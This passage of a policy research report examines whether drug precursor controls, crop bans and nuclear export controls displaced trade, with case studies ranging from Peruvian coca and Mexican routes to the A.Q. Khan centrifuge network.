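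Some of this shift would probably have happened anyway. Colombia's crop was already expanding before 1995, and the small groups that replaced the big cartels had no planes and needed coca closer to home. Friesendorf concludes that interdiction was one cause among several and that coca growing would have moved more slowly without it. How much interdiction contributed is unknown, partly because there is no agreed count of the flights it stopped. At a congressional hearing in 1994, estimates of the number of planes shot down over Peru ranged from 0 to 31.

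The campaign also changed where coca was grown and cocaine was made. Colombian traffickers replaced imported coca with coca grown in Colombia. Producers in Peru and Bolivia, who had lost many of their Colombian customers, made more cocaine themselves. In Bolivia, cocaine rose from 9% of the coca products seized in 1994 to 61% in 1995. Other traffickers moved paste by river, road or sea, or flew it through Brazil.

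### Mexican roads and simulated routes

Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, used close mayoral elections between 2007 and 2010 to separate the effect of enforcement on trafficking routes from other causes. From 2006, Mexico's conservative National Action Party (PAN) led a national crackdown on trafficking, and its mayors supported the effort. Dell compared towns where a PAN candidate narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost. The two groups should be similar because chance can decide a close election.

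To find out where the drugs went, Dell built a model of the Mexican road network. In the simplest version, traffickers take the shortest route from a drug-producing municipality to the US border, avoiding any municipality that has narrowly elected a PAN mayor. A fuller version adds a penalty for using the same road as many other traffickers. Each close PAN victory blocks some roads, so the model predicts which other municipalities will gain traffic. When a municipality gained a predicted route, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18%. Dell had not used changes in seizures to predict the routes, so this result is an independent test of the model.

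The 18% rise in seizures is good evidence that traffic moved, but it does not give a displacement rate. Dell explains that estimating the share of drugs diverted would require untenable assumptions about cultivation and seizure rates. Police may seize a larger or smaller share of drugs on a new route than on the old one, so traffic need not have risen by 18%.

The crackdowns also made trafficking more violent. Municipalities that narrowly elected a PAN mayor had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings a year per 100,000 people than those where the PAN narrowly lost. Most drug-related killings were of traffickers by other traffickers, and Dell's evidence suggests that rivals attacked groups that the police had weakened. On the alternative routes, the chance of at least one drug-related killing in a given month rose from 4.8% to 6.2%. Most of the extra harm therefore came from fighting for control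 of the original territory, and a displacement rate for drug shipments would not measure this harm.

*Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) simulates cocaine routes through Central America with an agent-based model, in which many separate decision-makers follow set rules. Simulated traffickers choose where to move cocaine in response to interdiction, and interdiction forces adapt in turn. Magliocca and colleagues report that the model realistically predicts where and when traffickers move, and they conclude that interdiction itself is the reason trafficking is so widespread and hard to eradicate.

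A simulation can show that certain rules are enough to produce a pattern, and it can compare policies that no government has tried. But a good match with real routes does not prove that traffickers follow those rules, because different rules could produce the same pattern. The claim that interdiction spreads trafficking depends on a simulated world with less interdiction, which nobody can check against data. Magliocca (2019) writes in *NarcoLogic 1.0.0*, the public entry for the model's code, that the model's purpose is to "compellingly demonstrate" that current efforts make trafficking networks more widespread and resilient. A model built to demonstrate a conclusion is weaker evidence for it than a prediction that could have failed, such as Dell's.

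### The Taliban's opium ban

The Taliban banned opium poppy cultivation in April 2022, when Afghanistan supplied most of the world's illegal opium. UNODC estimated from its surveys that the country's poppy area fell by 95% in one year, from 233,000 hectares in 2022, when farmers could still harvest the crop already in the ground, to 10,800 in 2023. Peru's coca crop had taken five years to fall by 70%. Afghanistan's poppy area stayed low, at 12,800 hectares in 2024 and 10,200 in 2025.

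Myanmar became the world's largest opium producer, mostly because Afghanistan's output collapsed. UNODC estimated Myanmar's poppy area at 40,100 hectares in 2022, 47,100 in 2023, 45,200 in 2024 and 53,100 in 2025. The increase of 13,000 hectares from 2022 to 2025 was about 6% of the fall in Afghanistan's poppy area. Even this increase may not be displacement, because Myanmar's poppy area had already grown by a third between 2021 and 2022, before the Afghan ban could have affected it, as the economy deteriorated after the military coup of February 2021.

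Satellite analysts and reporters have described new poppy fields in Balochistan, a Pakistani province on the Afghan border, some of them worked by Afghan farmers. It is reasonable to infer that the ban contributed, because it raised prices and left experienced growers without a crop. But images of a few districts cannot show how much Pakistan's total poppy cultivation has changed. In the early 1990s, the movement was in the opposite direction. Friesendorf cites Ralph Seccombe's finding that US and Pakistani enforcement helped push the heroin industry from Pakistan into Afghanistan.

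Evidence of a switch to other drugs is more indirect. UNODC has suggested that trafficking groups are turning from opium to methamphetamine, citing rising seizures in the region. But seizures depend on police effort as well as the size of the trade, and methamphetamine production in Afghanistan was growing before the ban.

The small increase in Myanmar suggests that even a crop can have a low displacement rate for a few years when one government controls most of the supply and can enforce a ban throughout its territory. Traders also held large stocks of opium from earlier harvests, which delayed the shortage that would draw in new growers. The rate could rise as those stocks run out.

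### From crops to manufactured goods

Drug crop production can move much more easily than production of advanced technology. Coca and poppy need suitable land, cheap labour and skills that many farmers already have. Friesendorf notes that many countries meet these conditions, and that the trade has so many competitors that others soon replace anyone the police remove. None of this holds for a true chokepoint such as ASML's machines, so the nearly complete replacement of Peruvian coca in the 1990s is a poor guide to the effects of controlling them, at least in the first few years.

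Evidence about trafficking routes transfers better to controlled technologies. A smuggler does not need to know how to make a chip, just as a driver in Mexico does not need to know how to make heroin. Dell expects diversion to be greatest when people can change location without giving up what they want to achieve, which describes reselling finished chips much better than making them. The Mexican results also suggest looking for displaced goods along the cheapest remaining routes, which officials can try to predict before a control takes effect.

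The air bridge shows how a control on trade between two stages of production can push each side to take over the other's work. Colombian buyers began to grow their own coca, and Peruvian and Bolivian growers began to make their own cocaine. Both changes were quick because neither stage needed much capital or specialised knowledge. A country that loses access to advanced chips has the same incentive to make its own, but making chips is much harder.

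## Natural experiments with precursor chemicals and prescription opioids

Production of some drugs is harder to relocate than coca growing. Makers of methamphetamine, a synthetic stimulant, long depended on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Producing these chemicals takes a complex, large-scale industrial process. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* draws on reporting by The Oregonian that traced the world's supply to nine factories.

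Precursors are chemicals that become part of the drug itself. They are the closest parallel in drug policy to a technology chokepoint, because a few firms make them legally and the substitutes are imperfect. The parallel is weaker further along the supply chain, where wholesalers and thousands of pharmacies sell the same chemicals. Governments have tried controls on both manufacture and sale.

*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviews 26 studies of 37 precursor controls and judges 14 of the controls effective. The controls that failed mostly covered chemicals that traffickers did not use, affected only small producers, or left other sources open. The count is at best a rough guide, because 20 of the studies come from the United States and some controls followed each other so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

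### The methamphetamine shock of 1995

A 1988 US law regulated bulk ephedrine powder but not tablets. Traffickers bought tablets from unscrupulous American companies and powder from abroad. In March 1994, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, customs inspectors at Dallas/Fort Worth airport seized 3.4 tonnes of ephedrine bound for a Mexican firm that did not exist. In 1995, a new law brought ephedrine tablets under control, and the authorities closed a company that had been diverting precursors.

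*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50% and treatment admissions by 35%. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%, and felony arrests for the drug halved, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

The price returned to its old level within four months, while purity, admissions and arrests came close to their old levels within eighteen months. The price alone makes the recovery look faster than it was, because buyers who paid the old price were still getting a diluted drug. Few users seem to have switched to other drugs. According to Giommoni and colleagues' summary, hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and cannabis did not change, though those for alcohol rose slightly.

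Dobkin and Nicosia studied a single event, but a sudden change in so many separate records, for one drug only, is hard to explain any other way. A team led by James Cunningham also found large effects. According to Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, the team estimated that methamphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 48% in California, 71% in Arizona and 52% in Nevada after the 1995 law. The law and the company's closure came so close together that it is difficult to separate their effects.

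Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who credited the success to the highly concentrated supply of precursors and warned that it might be difficult to repeat with cocaine or heroin.

### New sources of the same chemicals

Producers recovered by finding precursors that the rules did not cover. A 1996 law tightened limits on cold medicines but exempted blister packs, and a 2000 law lowered the limits but kept the exemption. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how each federal law led producers to switch to sources that were still unregulated. Some of those sources were abroad. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) testified that Canada became a supplier of pseudoephedrine after enforcement operations reduced the illegal trade within the United States.

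By 2004 many small American laboratories were making methamphetamine from cold medicine. Over the next two years, 35 states limited how much of the medicine customers could buy. Because the laws took effect at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare changes in states that had acted with changes in states that had not yet acted.

The number of laboratories that police discovered fell by 36%. If police found the same share of laboratories as before, the number in operation also fell by 36%. The true fall may have been larger, because some police forces used the pharmacies' new logbooks to find laboratories. Most of the reduction was in small and medium-sized laboratories, so production capacity fell by only about 26%.

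The laws seem to have had little effect on users. Estimates of the change in average price per gram ranged from −$1.83 to +$2.89, depending on the statistical model, compared with a price of $49 before the laws. None of these changes was statistically significant. Purity rose slightly, if it changed at all, and drug tests of workers and hospital patients showed no significant change in use. Dobkin and colleagues infer that users obtained methamphetamine from outside their state, and suggest Mexico as a source. Between 2004 and 2006, the amount seized at the south-western border rose by 19% and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35%.

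These results suggest a displacement rate near 1, but the drug tests cannot establish it. The DEA estimated that all but the largest domestic laboratories supplied only about 35% of US consumption in 2004. Cutting that supply by 26% would have reduced consumption by about 9% even if nobody had replaced it. The workplace tests could rule out only changes of more than about 10%, so they might have missed a fall of that size. They also measure quantity poorly, because methamphetamine is detectable for three to five days and halving the dose shortens that period by only 9 to 12 hours.

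Better evidence of displacement comes from a 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, which Giommoni and colleagues summarise. It estimated that the controls raised the cost of domestic production by 114–190%, while prices rose by only 30–55%. The share of methamphetamine from Mexico rose from about 60% to 75–85% near the border, and from 40% to 60–75% in the areas farthest from it. These imports offset 62–83% of the price increase that would otherwise have occurred. The two studies differ on whether prices rose, but both suggest that the laws achieved so little because of Mexican supply.

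Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), a different team from James Cunningham's, found fewer small methamphetamine laboratories but no effect on the drug's price. They also note that displacement ran in the other direction when Mexico restricted precursor imports in 2008 and 2009, and American laboratories became more active again.

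Closing laboratories had some value even if drug use stayed the same, because laboratories produce toxic waste. But to the extent that production moved to Mexico, some of that harm presumably moved with it.

### Who took over, and what they made

Economic theory predicts that controls favour people who are good at evading them, and evidence from the Czech Republic provides some support for this. The country's methamphetamine market consisted mainly of small producers when the government tightened precursor rules in 2009. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found no clear change in overall arrests or non-fatal poisonings, but growing involvement of organised crime and foreign nationals. These groups brought in precursors from neighbouring countries with looser rules.

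Evidence from Canada is harder to interpret. The country introduced two sets of precursor rules in 2003, and the purity of methamphetamine in the United States rose by about 16 percentage points after the first and 14 after the second. Purity fell by 14 points after a third set in 2004. Methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in Canada rose by about 20% after both the second and third sets. James Cunningham's team suggested that sophisticated groups had replaced small producers. Giommoni doubts this, because other research found that the number of Canadian sellers was growing, and because three similar sets of rules should not have had such different effects.

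Mexico began to restrict the methamphetamine precursor pseudoephedrine in 2005 and closed a company accused of importing it illegally in 2007. After the closure, admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. Producers switched to a different precursor that initially yielded weaker methamphetamine, so some of the benefit may have come from less harmful doses rather than lower consumption.

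That benefit did not last, and methamphetamine made from the newer precursor became at least as strong as the original. DEA's *Methamphetamine Profiling Program* (2025) reports that samples seized in the United States in 2022 averaged 96.6% purity, with similarly high potency, and that producers had made them mainly from that precursor.

### Chemicals for making cocaine

Cocaine production also requires industrial chemicals, and the 1988 US law restricted exports of one of them from 1989. According to James Cunningham's team, the US price of cocaine rose by 36%, but the effects lasted only one to two years. US production and exports of a direct substitute, sodium permanganate, surged in the early 2000s, and the government restricted it too in December 2006. The team estimated that the price of cocaine then doubled, its purity fell by 35%, and the number of people who had used it in the past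 year fell by 32%. There was little sign of recovery when the studies ended, five to eight years later.

By contrast, the effects of methamphetamine controls typically lasted four months to two years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that methamphetamine producers can easily relocate and switch to other chemicals, whereas cocaine producers have fewer substitutes and sites that are harder to move. The 2006 rule's effect may also have lasted longer than that of the earlier rule because it closed off the main substitute.

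However, there are good reasons to doubt that the rule caused such a large change. Giommoni points out that cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca field to an American street, yet the studies assume that the effects began as soon as the rule did. James Cunningham's team argued that producers had no stockpiles of the chemical, but a lack of stockpiles does not explain why cocaine already on its way north would become scarce. In addition, Colombia's new defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, moved resources in 2006 from eradicating coca to disrupting cocaine production and trafficking. Cocaine seizures rose by 60% between 2006 and 2009, and laboratory closures by 26%.

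Europe also gets its cocaine from South America, so if the chemical rule reduced production there, European prices should have risen too. Giommoni and colleagues call for this kind of test. Until someone does it, the cocaine result is promising but much less secure than the evidence from the 1995 methamphetamine shock.

### From OxyContin to heroin

The best-known case of displacement to a less safe product followed a change to OxyContin, a prescription pill that slowly releases the opioid painkiller oxycodone. Some people crushed the pill to snort or inject the full dose at once. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. Misuse of OxyContin fell, as did related overdose deaths and reports to poison centres, according to *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*. But people with an opioid addiction could turn to heroin, which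 has similar effects.

The new OxyContin pill reached every state at the same time, so there was no unaffected state to use as a comparison. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* reports that heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been highest, as expected if the new pill pushed people towards heroin. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) likewise found that deaths shifted from prescription opioids to heroin.

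Data on people entering treatment for opioid dependence fit this account. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* describes a study by Cicero and colleagues that followed these patients from July 2009 to March 2012 and found that the share using heroin rose after the new pill arrived.

Deaths can shift to heroin even if most users do not switch to it. If heroin were five times as deadly per user as crushed OxyContin, total deaths would stay the same if just one in five of those who gave up the pill moved to heroin.

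Comparing states rules out causes that affected all of them equally, but not causes that were stronger in states with more misuse. The crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that supplied opioids with little medical supervision, may have been one such cause, because it also cut off people who misused the drugs. Changes in the heroin market may have been another. *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* notes that heroin became cheaper, purer and more plentiful as prescription opioids became harder to get. The fall in price could explain the difference between states only if it was larger in states with more misuse.

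*The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* calls the evidence mixed and cites research that places the start of the switch to heroin before 2010. If so, the new pill cannot explain the whole rise, though it may have added to it. The article also notes that only a small proportion of patients prescribed opioids seem to move on to heroin. This objection is weaker because the new pill mainly affected people who were already misusing the old one, and they are much more likely to switch.

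The long-run effects may be worse than the early ones. Traffickers began adding fentanyl to heroin in 2012 or 2013, according to *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic*, which describes fentanyl and related drugs as at least 30 times as potent as heroin. Anyone who had moved from pills to heroin was then exposed to fentanyl. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* raises the possibility that the new pill and tighter prescribing together diverted people to heroin and fentanyl. It is uncertain how many of the later deaths to attribute to the 2010 change, because fentanyl would probably have spread without it.

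Despite these doubts, people who switched to heroin clearly became less visible and less safe. Unlike heroin, a factory-made pill contains a known dose, and its sale leaves a prescription record. The result also depends on how people were using the original drug. In Canada, where governments debated requiring pills to be hard to crush, most opioid deaths did not involve snorting or injecting pills, so the requirement could have prevented only a minority of them.

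### Fentanyl and the supply shock

Fentanyl is so potent that a small parcel can supply many users, and sellers in China used to post it directly to buyers in the United States. In 2019 China controlled all fentanyl-type drugs as a class. Mexican traffickers, some of whom already made fentanyl, became the main suppliers, using precursors from China. The control on the finished drug had left this earlier stage of the supply chain open. Nitazenes, a separate family of synthetic opioids that the Chinese rule did not cover, began to appear in several countries at about the same time, though the timing alone does not show that the rule was responsible.

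US deaths from synthetic opioids rose to a peak of 76,000 in 2023 and fell by more than a third by the end of 2024. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) argue in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* that a major disruption in supply helps explain the fall. They combined US and Canadian government data with discussions on Reddit, and suggest that the disruption was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". The team included Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Harold Pollack, whose earlier work had found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises drug prices, so they were unlikely to credit a supply control without good evidence.

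Others favour different explanations. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to safer patterns of drug use and wider access to naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, though it accepts that a supply shock may have contributed. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions the possibility that many of the people at highest risk had already died.

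The drug's potency helps distinguish between these explanations. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) reports that fentanyl became scarcer and weaker. More naloxone or a smaller population at risk would reduce deaths without weakening the drug. Deaths also fell in Canada, which makes a purely American cause less likely. There is therefore fairly good evidence for a supply shock, but weaker evidence that China caused it. Giommoni and colleagues searched for studies up to February 2024 and found none on fentanyl precursors that met their standards.

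The fall has already lasted longer than the methamphetamine shock of 1995. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in January that overdose deaths were still declining. But the Inter-American Dialogue (2026) noted in April that fentanyl remained the leading cause of fatal overdoses in the United States, and that traffickers continued to introduce deadly new synthetic drugs.

### What decides the outcome

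The effect of a control depends first on which sources remain. The United States restricted the same precursors in 1995 and in 2004–2006, but in 1995 it disrupted suppliers of large producers, whereas the later laws mainly affected people who bought from pharmacies. Similarly, in Giommoni and colleagues' review, 5 of the 10 controls on wholesale trade were effective, as were both closures of companies that diverted precursors, compared with only 7 of the 25 controls on retail sales. Some of those 7 reduced only the number of small laboratories.

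| Control | What remained available | How long before substitutes took over | How the substitute compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine precursors, 1995 | Unregulated products and foreign supplies | About 18 months | Same drug, diluted at first |
| Pharmacy limits, 2004–2006 | Mexican methamphetamine | No clear interruption | Same drug, at least as pure |
| Cocaine chemical, 2006 | Few known substitutes | More than five years, if the control was the cause | Same drug, less pure |
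| OxyContin reformulation, 2010 | Heroin | Less than two years | More dangerous |
| Fentanyl precursors, around 2023 | Uncertain | Deaths still falling after more than two years | Weaker fentanyl, but new synthetic drugs |

The faster substitutes appear, the shorter any benefit lasts, but a temporary benefit can still be worth having. Halving hospital admissions for a few months spares many people a hospital stay.

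The danger of the substitute matters most when a control makes the original product hard to get. The pharmacy limits failed, but they left users with much the same drug as before, so the failure did little additional harm. The OxyContin reformulation reduced misuse of the pill but left people addicted to opioids with a more dangerous alternative.

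## Case reconstruction of the A.Q. Khan nuclear network

Investigators of the nuclear smuggling network that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, built from the 1970s know many of the people, routes and dates involved, but not the total volume of trade. Drug researchers, by contrast, can often measure how much of a trade moved but can seldom identify who moved it. In the Khan case, the order of events still helps to separate the changes that followed a tighter control from those that had other causes.

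### The gas centrifuge

Nuclear weapons and most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium, which contains a larger share of the light isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a uranium gas at very high speed inside a hollow tube called the rotor. Heavier molecules press towards the wall, so the machine can draw off the lighter ones separately. One machine separates very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them.

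The rotor made the centrifuge a chokepoint. Physics Today (2008) explains that output rises steeply with the rotor's speed, and that high speeds require a strong, light material. At first only nuclear-armed states and their close allies had the technology. Centrifuge plants are also hard to detect because they look like ordinary factories and use about one-sixtieth as much power per square metre as an older type of enrichment plant.

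### Buying for Pakistan

In May 1972 Khan joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he visited Urenco's Dutch plant within a week, without official clearance. In 1974 he had 16 days of unsupervised access to documents on Urenco's advanced German designs. India tested a nuclear device that May, and in September Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers.

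India's nuclear test gave Pakistan a motive, and Khan was able to get the designs because security was poor. No export control prompted any of this. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) found no evidence that Pakistan had planted Khan in the firm.

Pakistan was also pursuing plutonium, the other material for a bomb, and a French company had agreed to supply a plant for extracting it. The United States pressed France, and the plant was never finished. Pakistan had begun buying centrifuge parts by August 1975, while it was still pursuing the French plant, so American pressure did not start the uranium programme by displacing Pakistan to a less visible method. The pressure did leave Pakistan dependent on uranium until a new reactor opened in 1998.

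The early purchases were not displaced trade either, because few rules restricted them. Two Dutch companies delivered 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. The Dutch government asked them not to, but it had no export ban that covered the tubes.

Seven countries responded to India's test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members agreed to export listed nuclear equipment only under international inspection. Most Western countries controlled centrifuges and their major parts but not the basic components, so Khan's buyers concentrated on the parts, materials and machine tools that remained available. They also gave false information about end users and chose goods that fell just outside the control lists. The NSG did not agree to control dual-use goods until after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

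The move from complete equipment to parts is the clearest case of displacement in Khan's buying years, and it may have slowed Pakistan's enrichment program. Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978, but its main plant was not fully operational until 1984. Controls were only one possible reason for the delay. Breivik and Toft also blame political pressure to produce results quickly, which led engineers to put speed before precision, so machines broke down and had to be replaced.

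Officials also chose not to use powers they had. American intelligence officers twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, because they wanted to keep watching him. A Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was overturned on a technicality two years later. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, then waived the sanctions from 1981 to 1989 because it needed an ally against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. The network's survival through the 1980s is therefore weak evidence of what determined enforcement would have achieved.

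### From buyer to seller

In the mid-1980s Khan began ordering about twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Pakistan was also replacing its first centrifuge, the aluminium-rotor P-1, with the faster, steel-rotor P-2. That left Khan with surplus machines, a list of suppliers and designs he could copy at almost no cost.

Iran became the first major customer in 1987, and in the mid-1990s it received about 500 P-1 machines. Iraq turned down an offer in 1990 because it suspected a trap. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, possibly in exchange for help with missiles. Libya began buying in 1997.

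Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), attribute the sales to profit, business for Khan's foreign partners, pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls. Surplus stock made the sales easy. None of these factors depended on a new restriction on Khan, so his decision to sell was not displacement.

Export controls probably pushed Khan's customers to buy from him. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, argues that if controls had not been at least partly successful, Iran and Libya could have bought from established suppliers. The Dutch sale of rotor tubes supports this, since it shows that ordinary companies would sell such parts when no rule stopped them.

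The displaced trade was also less visible and more dangerous. Khan did not require the international inspection of the plant that an established supplier would have. He also gave Libya drawings for almost all of a nuclear warhead, based on a Chinese design from the 1960s. Albright and Hinderstein (2006) report in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* that Libya handed the documents to inspectors in two shopping bags from a Pakistani clothing shop. Even a low displacement rate could have done great harm if each displaced sale came with a bomb design.

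### The Libyan order

By 2000 Libya had ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, which could enrich enough uranium for about ten weapons a year. Each machine has around 100 parts, so the network needed about a million. Surplus stock could not meet an order that large, and the network turned from reselling to manufacturing. It contracted at least half a dozen workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, each making different parts. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African company, Tradefin, made equipment for moving uranium gas in and out of the centrifuges.

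In December 2001 a Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), agreed to make 25,000 aluminium components. That is only 2.5% of the total of one million, so Albright and Hinderstein's estimate that SCOPE supplied 15% of the components may refer to types of component rather than individual pieces. SCOPE's staff told police that they thought the parts were for the gas industry in Dubai. The parts went to Dubai, where the network repackaged most of its goods for Libya in a free zone with few checks.

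Dividing the work made the project hard to recognise, because each customs service saw only what crossed its own border. Forden's *Avoiding Enrichment* cites the Malaysian police's argument that nobody could identify the final device without seeing a large part of it.

Because the network kept its suppliers ignorant, lawful companies also stayed in the trade, although economic theory predicts that they will be the first to leave. Some did leave, such as Leybold Heraeus, a German maker of vacuum equipment that had been a major supplier to several secret nuclear programmes before it reformed in the early 1990s. But a company that does not know it is in an illegal trade has no reason to leave and does not charge extra for the risk, so the network could buy from lawful companies at something closer to lawful prices.

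Intelligence work, not export licensing, exposed the network. American agencies had partly penetrated it by 2000. On 4 October 2003, American and Italian authorities removed five containers from a German-owned ship, the BBC China, at the Italian port of Taranto. The containers held SCOPE's parts for about 1,000 centrifuges. Even with informants inside the network, the searchers missed another container on the ship, which held parts from Turkey. That container reached Libya in March 2004. Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

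Inspectors in Libya found much less than a working plant. Libya had received no rotor tubes under the large order, and no bellows, the flexible joints between sections of a rotor. Tradefin had tried to make the rotors and failed. Many workshops could make casings, but the network had not found a reliable source of rotors, the hardest part to make. It had got around the controls on complete centrifuges but had not overcome the manufacturing difficulty that made them a chokepoint.

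Libya also lacked the skills to use what it bought. Much of the equipment was barely unpacked, according to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Some of Khan's goods were so poor that he had to send replacements. In the 1980s, Libya had bought a plant to produce uranium gas without buying training for its technicians, and it never used the plant. Libya also paid heavily for its isolation. The CIA thought Khan had charged $100 million, but Libyan officials said they had understood the price to be $200 million.

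Albright and Hinderstein thought that Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. Libya would have needed a source of rotors. One possible source was a parts workshop that the network had planned in Libya, and it had already delivered much of the machinery. It is doubtful that Libyan engineers could have succeeded where Tradefin failed, but the seizure ended the project before anyone could find out.

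### Weak controls or convenient business

Malaysia and Dubai seem to show that controls push trade from strict countries to lax ones. Malaysia was outside the NSG, and its police concluded that SCOPE had broken no Malaysian law because the country's nuclear licensing act did not cover the parts. Dubai's free zone attracted little scrutiny.

The network's use of Malaysia and Dubai also has a commercial explanation. Malaysia had good precision engineering, and Dubai was a convenient centre for shipping and payments. B.S.A. Tahir, the network's chief organiser, ran a business in Dubai and had a Malaysian wife. Salisbury (2018), in *Exploring the use of 'third countries' in proliferation networks*, compared Khan's use of Malaysia with later Iranian and North Korean operations there. He concluded that a country's level of development and the network's personal connections often matter as much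 as lax regulation.

Turkey and South Africa are better tests than Malaysia of whether the network chose countries only for their lack of export rules, because both belonged to the NSG and the network used them anyway. Both enforced their rules poorly, and membership made some purchases easier because other members sent them goods with few checks. The network seems to have looked for countries with capable workshops, trusted contacts and weak enforcement, regardless of what their laws required.

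Salisbury also cites a count by Ian Stewart and Nick Gillard of 122 cases of illicit Iranian procurement. China appeared in 38, the United Arab Emirates in 13, the United States in six, Austria in five, Spain in four and Malaysia in three. This suggests that buyers also go where the goods are available. But countries with strong enforcement discover more of the cases on their territory, so the count probably understates the role of countries with lax enforcement.

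The timing gives only limited support to the idea that tighter controls drove production to Malaysia. The main event before the move was Khan's removal from his laboratory in March 2001. Pakistani officials have attributed this to his corruption, and a US congressional report credited American pressure. President Pervez Musharraf later said suspicions about nuclear sales had been critical to the decision. Breivik and Toft describe the Malaysian factory as a substitute for the laboratory. Pressure on Khan may therefore have displaced some production, but the Libyan order was so large that the network would probably have needed outside factories anyway.

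### Could the customers have managed alone?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former State Department adviser, doubts that controls can stop a determined country. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or any material that export controls can reach. He bases this on the machine's technical requirements, secret American and British studies, and the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), writes in the review *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 succeeded without outside help.

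In MIT News' *3 Questions* (2014), Kemp says that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing caught up with once-advanced technology. If so, the basic centrifuge stopped being a chokepoint around the time governments were strengthening their controls on it. Kemp concludes that governments should rely more on reducing the security threats and desire for status that lead states to want nuclear weapons.

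The main reply is that controls slow proliferation. Albright and Hinderstein, writing before Kemp's article, judged that Iran and Libya would have been "severely hindered" without the network, which let Iran skip many difficult research steps. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an early American study that supports both sides. The study found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly develop a centrifuge plant, but would need foreign help to do so quickly.

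Kemp accepts part of this reply. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he does not want to abolish controls and considers them useful against high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. Controls also force countries to solve problems for themselves. The disagreement is about how much delay controls cause and whether governments use that time well.

The length of the delay is hard to measure. Iran received its first designs in 1987 but did not test a complete 164-machine cascade until April 2006. That is a long time for a country with Khan's help, but Iran suspended its work for part of that period, and nobody knows how fast it would have gone with free access to the market. Iraq also started in 1987, made little progress until several German engineers helped it, and tested a single machine just before the war of January 1991. Testing one machine is much easier than testing a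 cascade, but the Iraqi case suggests that experienced people can save more time than imported parts.

Kemp's 20 countries include Italy and Sweden, whose success is weak evidence of what Libya could do. Kemp agrees that Libya, and possibly Iraq, lacked institutions capable of running a research programme, and that controls can worsen such weaknesses. This suggests that controls work better against buyers who need a complete package than against those who can learn to make the product. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist, argued in 2005 that the spread of nuclear weapons was not inevitable and that governments should target the hubs of supply networks. Libya's dependence on Khan is consistent with that advice.

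Controls can also aid detection, because foreign purchases create shipping records and potential informants. Libya was caught through its imports. A country that makes its own centrifuges leaves fewer traces, and according to *Physics Today*, it is impractical to detect a secret plant from its emissions unless its location is already known. If Kemp is right about how many countries can build centrifuges, stricter controls could push the most capable of them towards production that is slower but harder to detect.

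### The response after 2004

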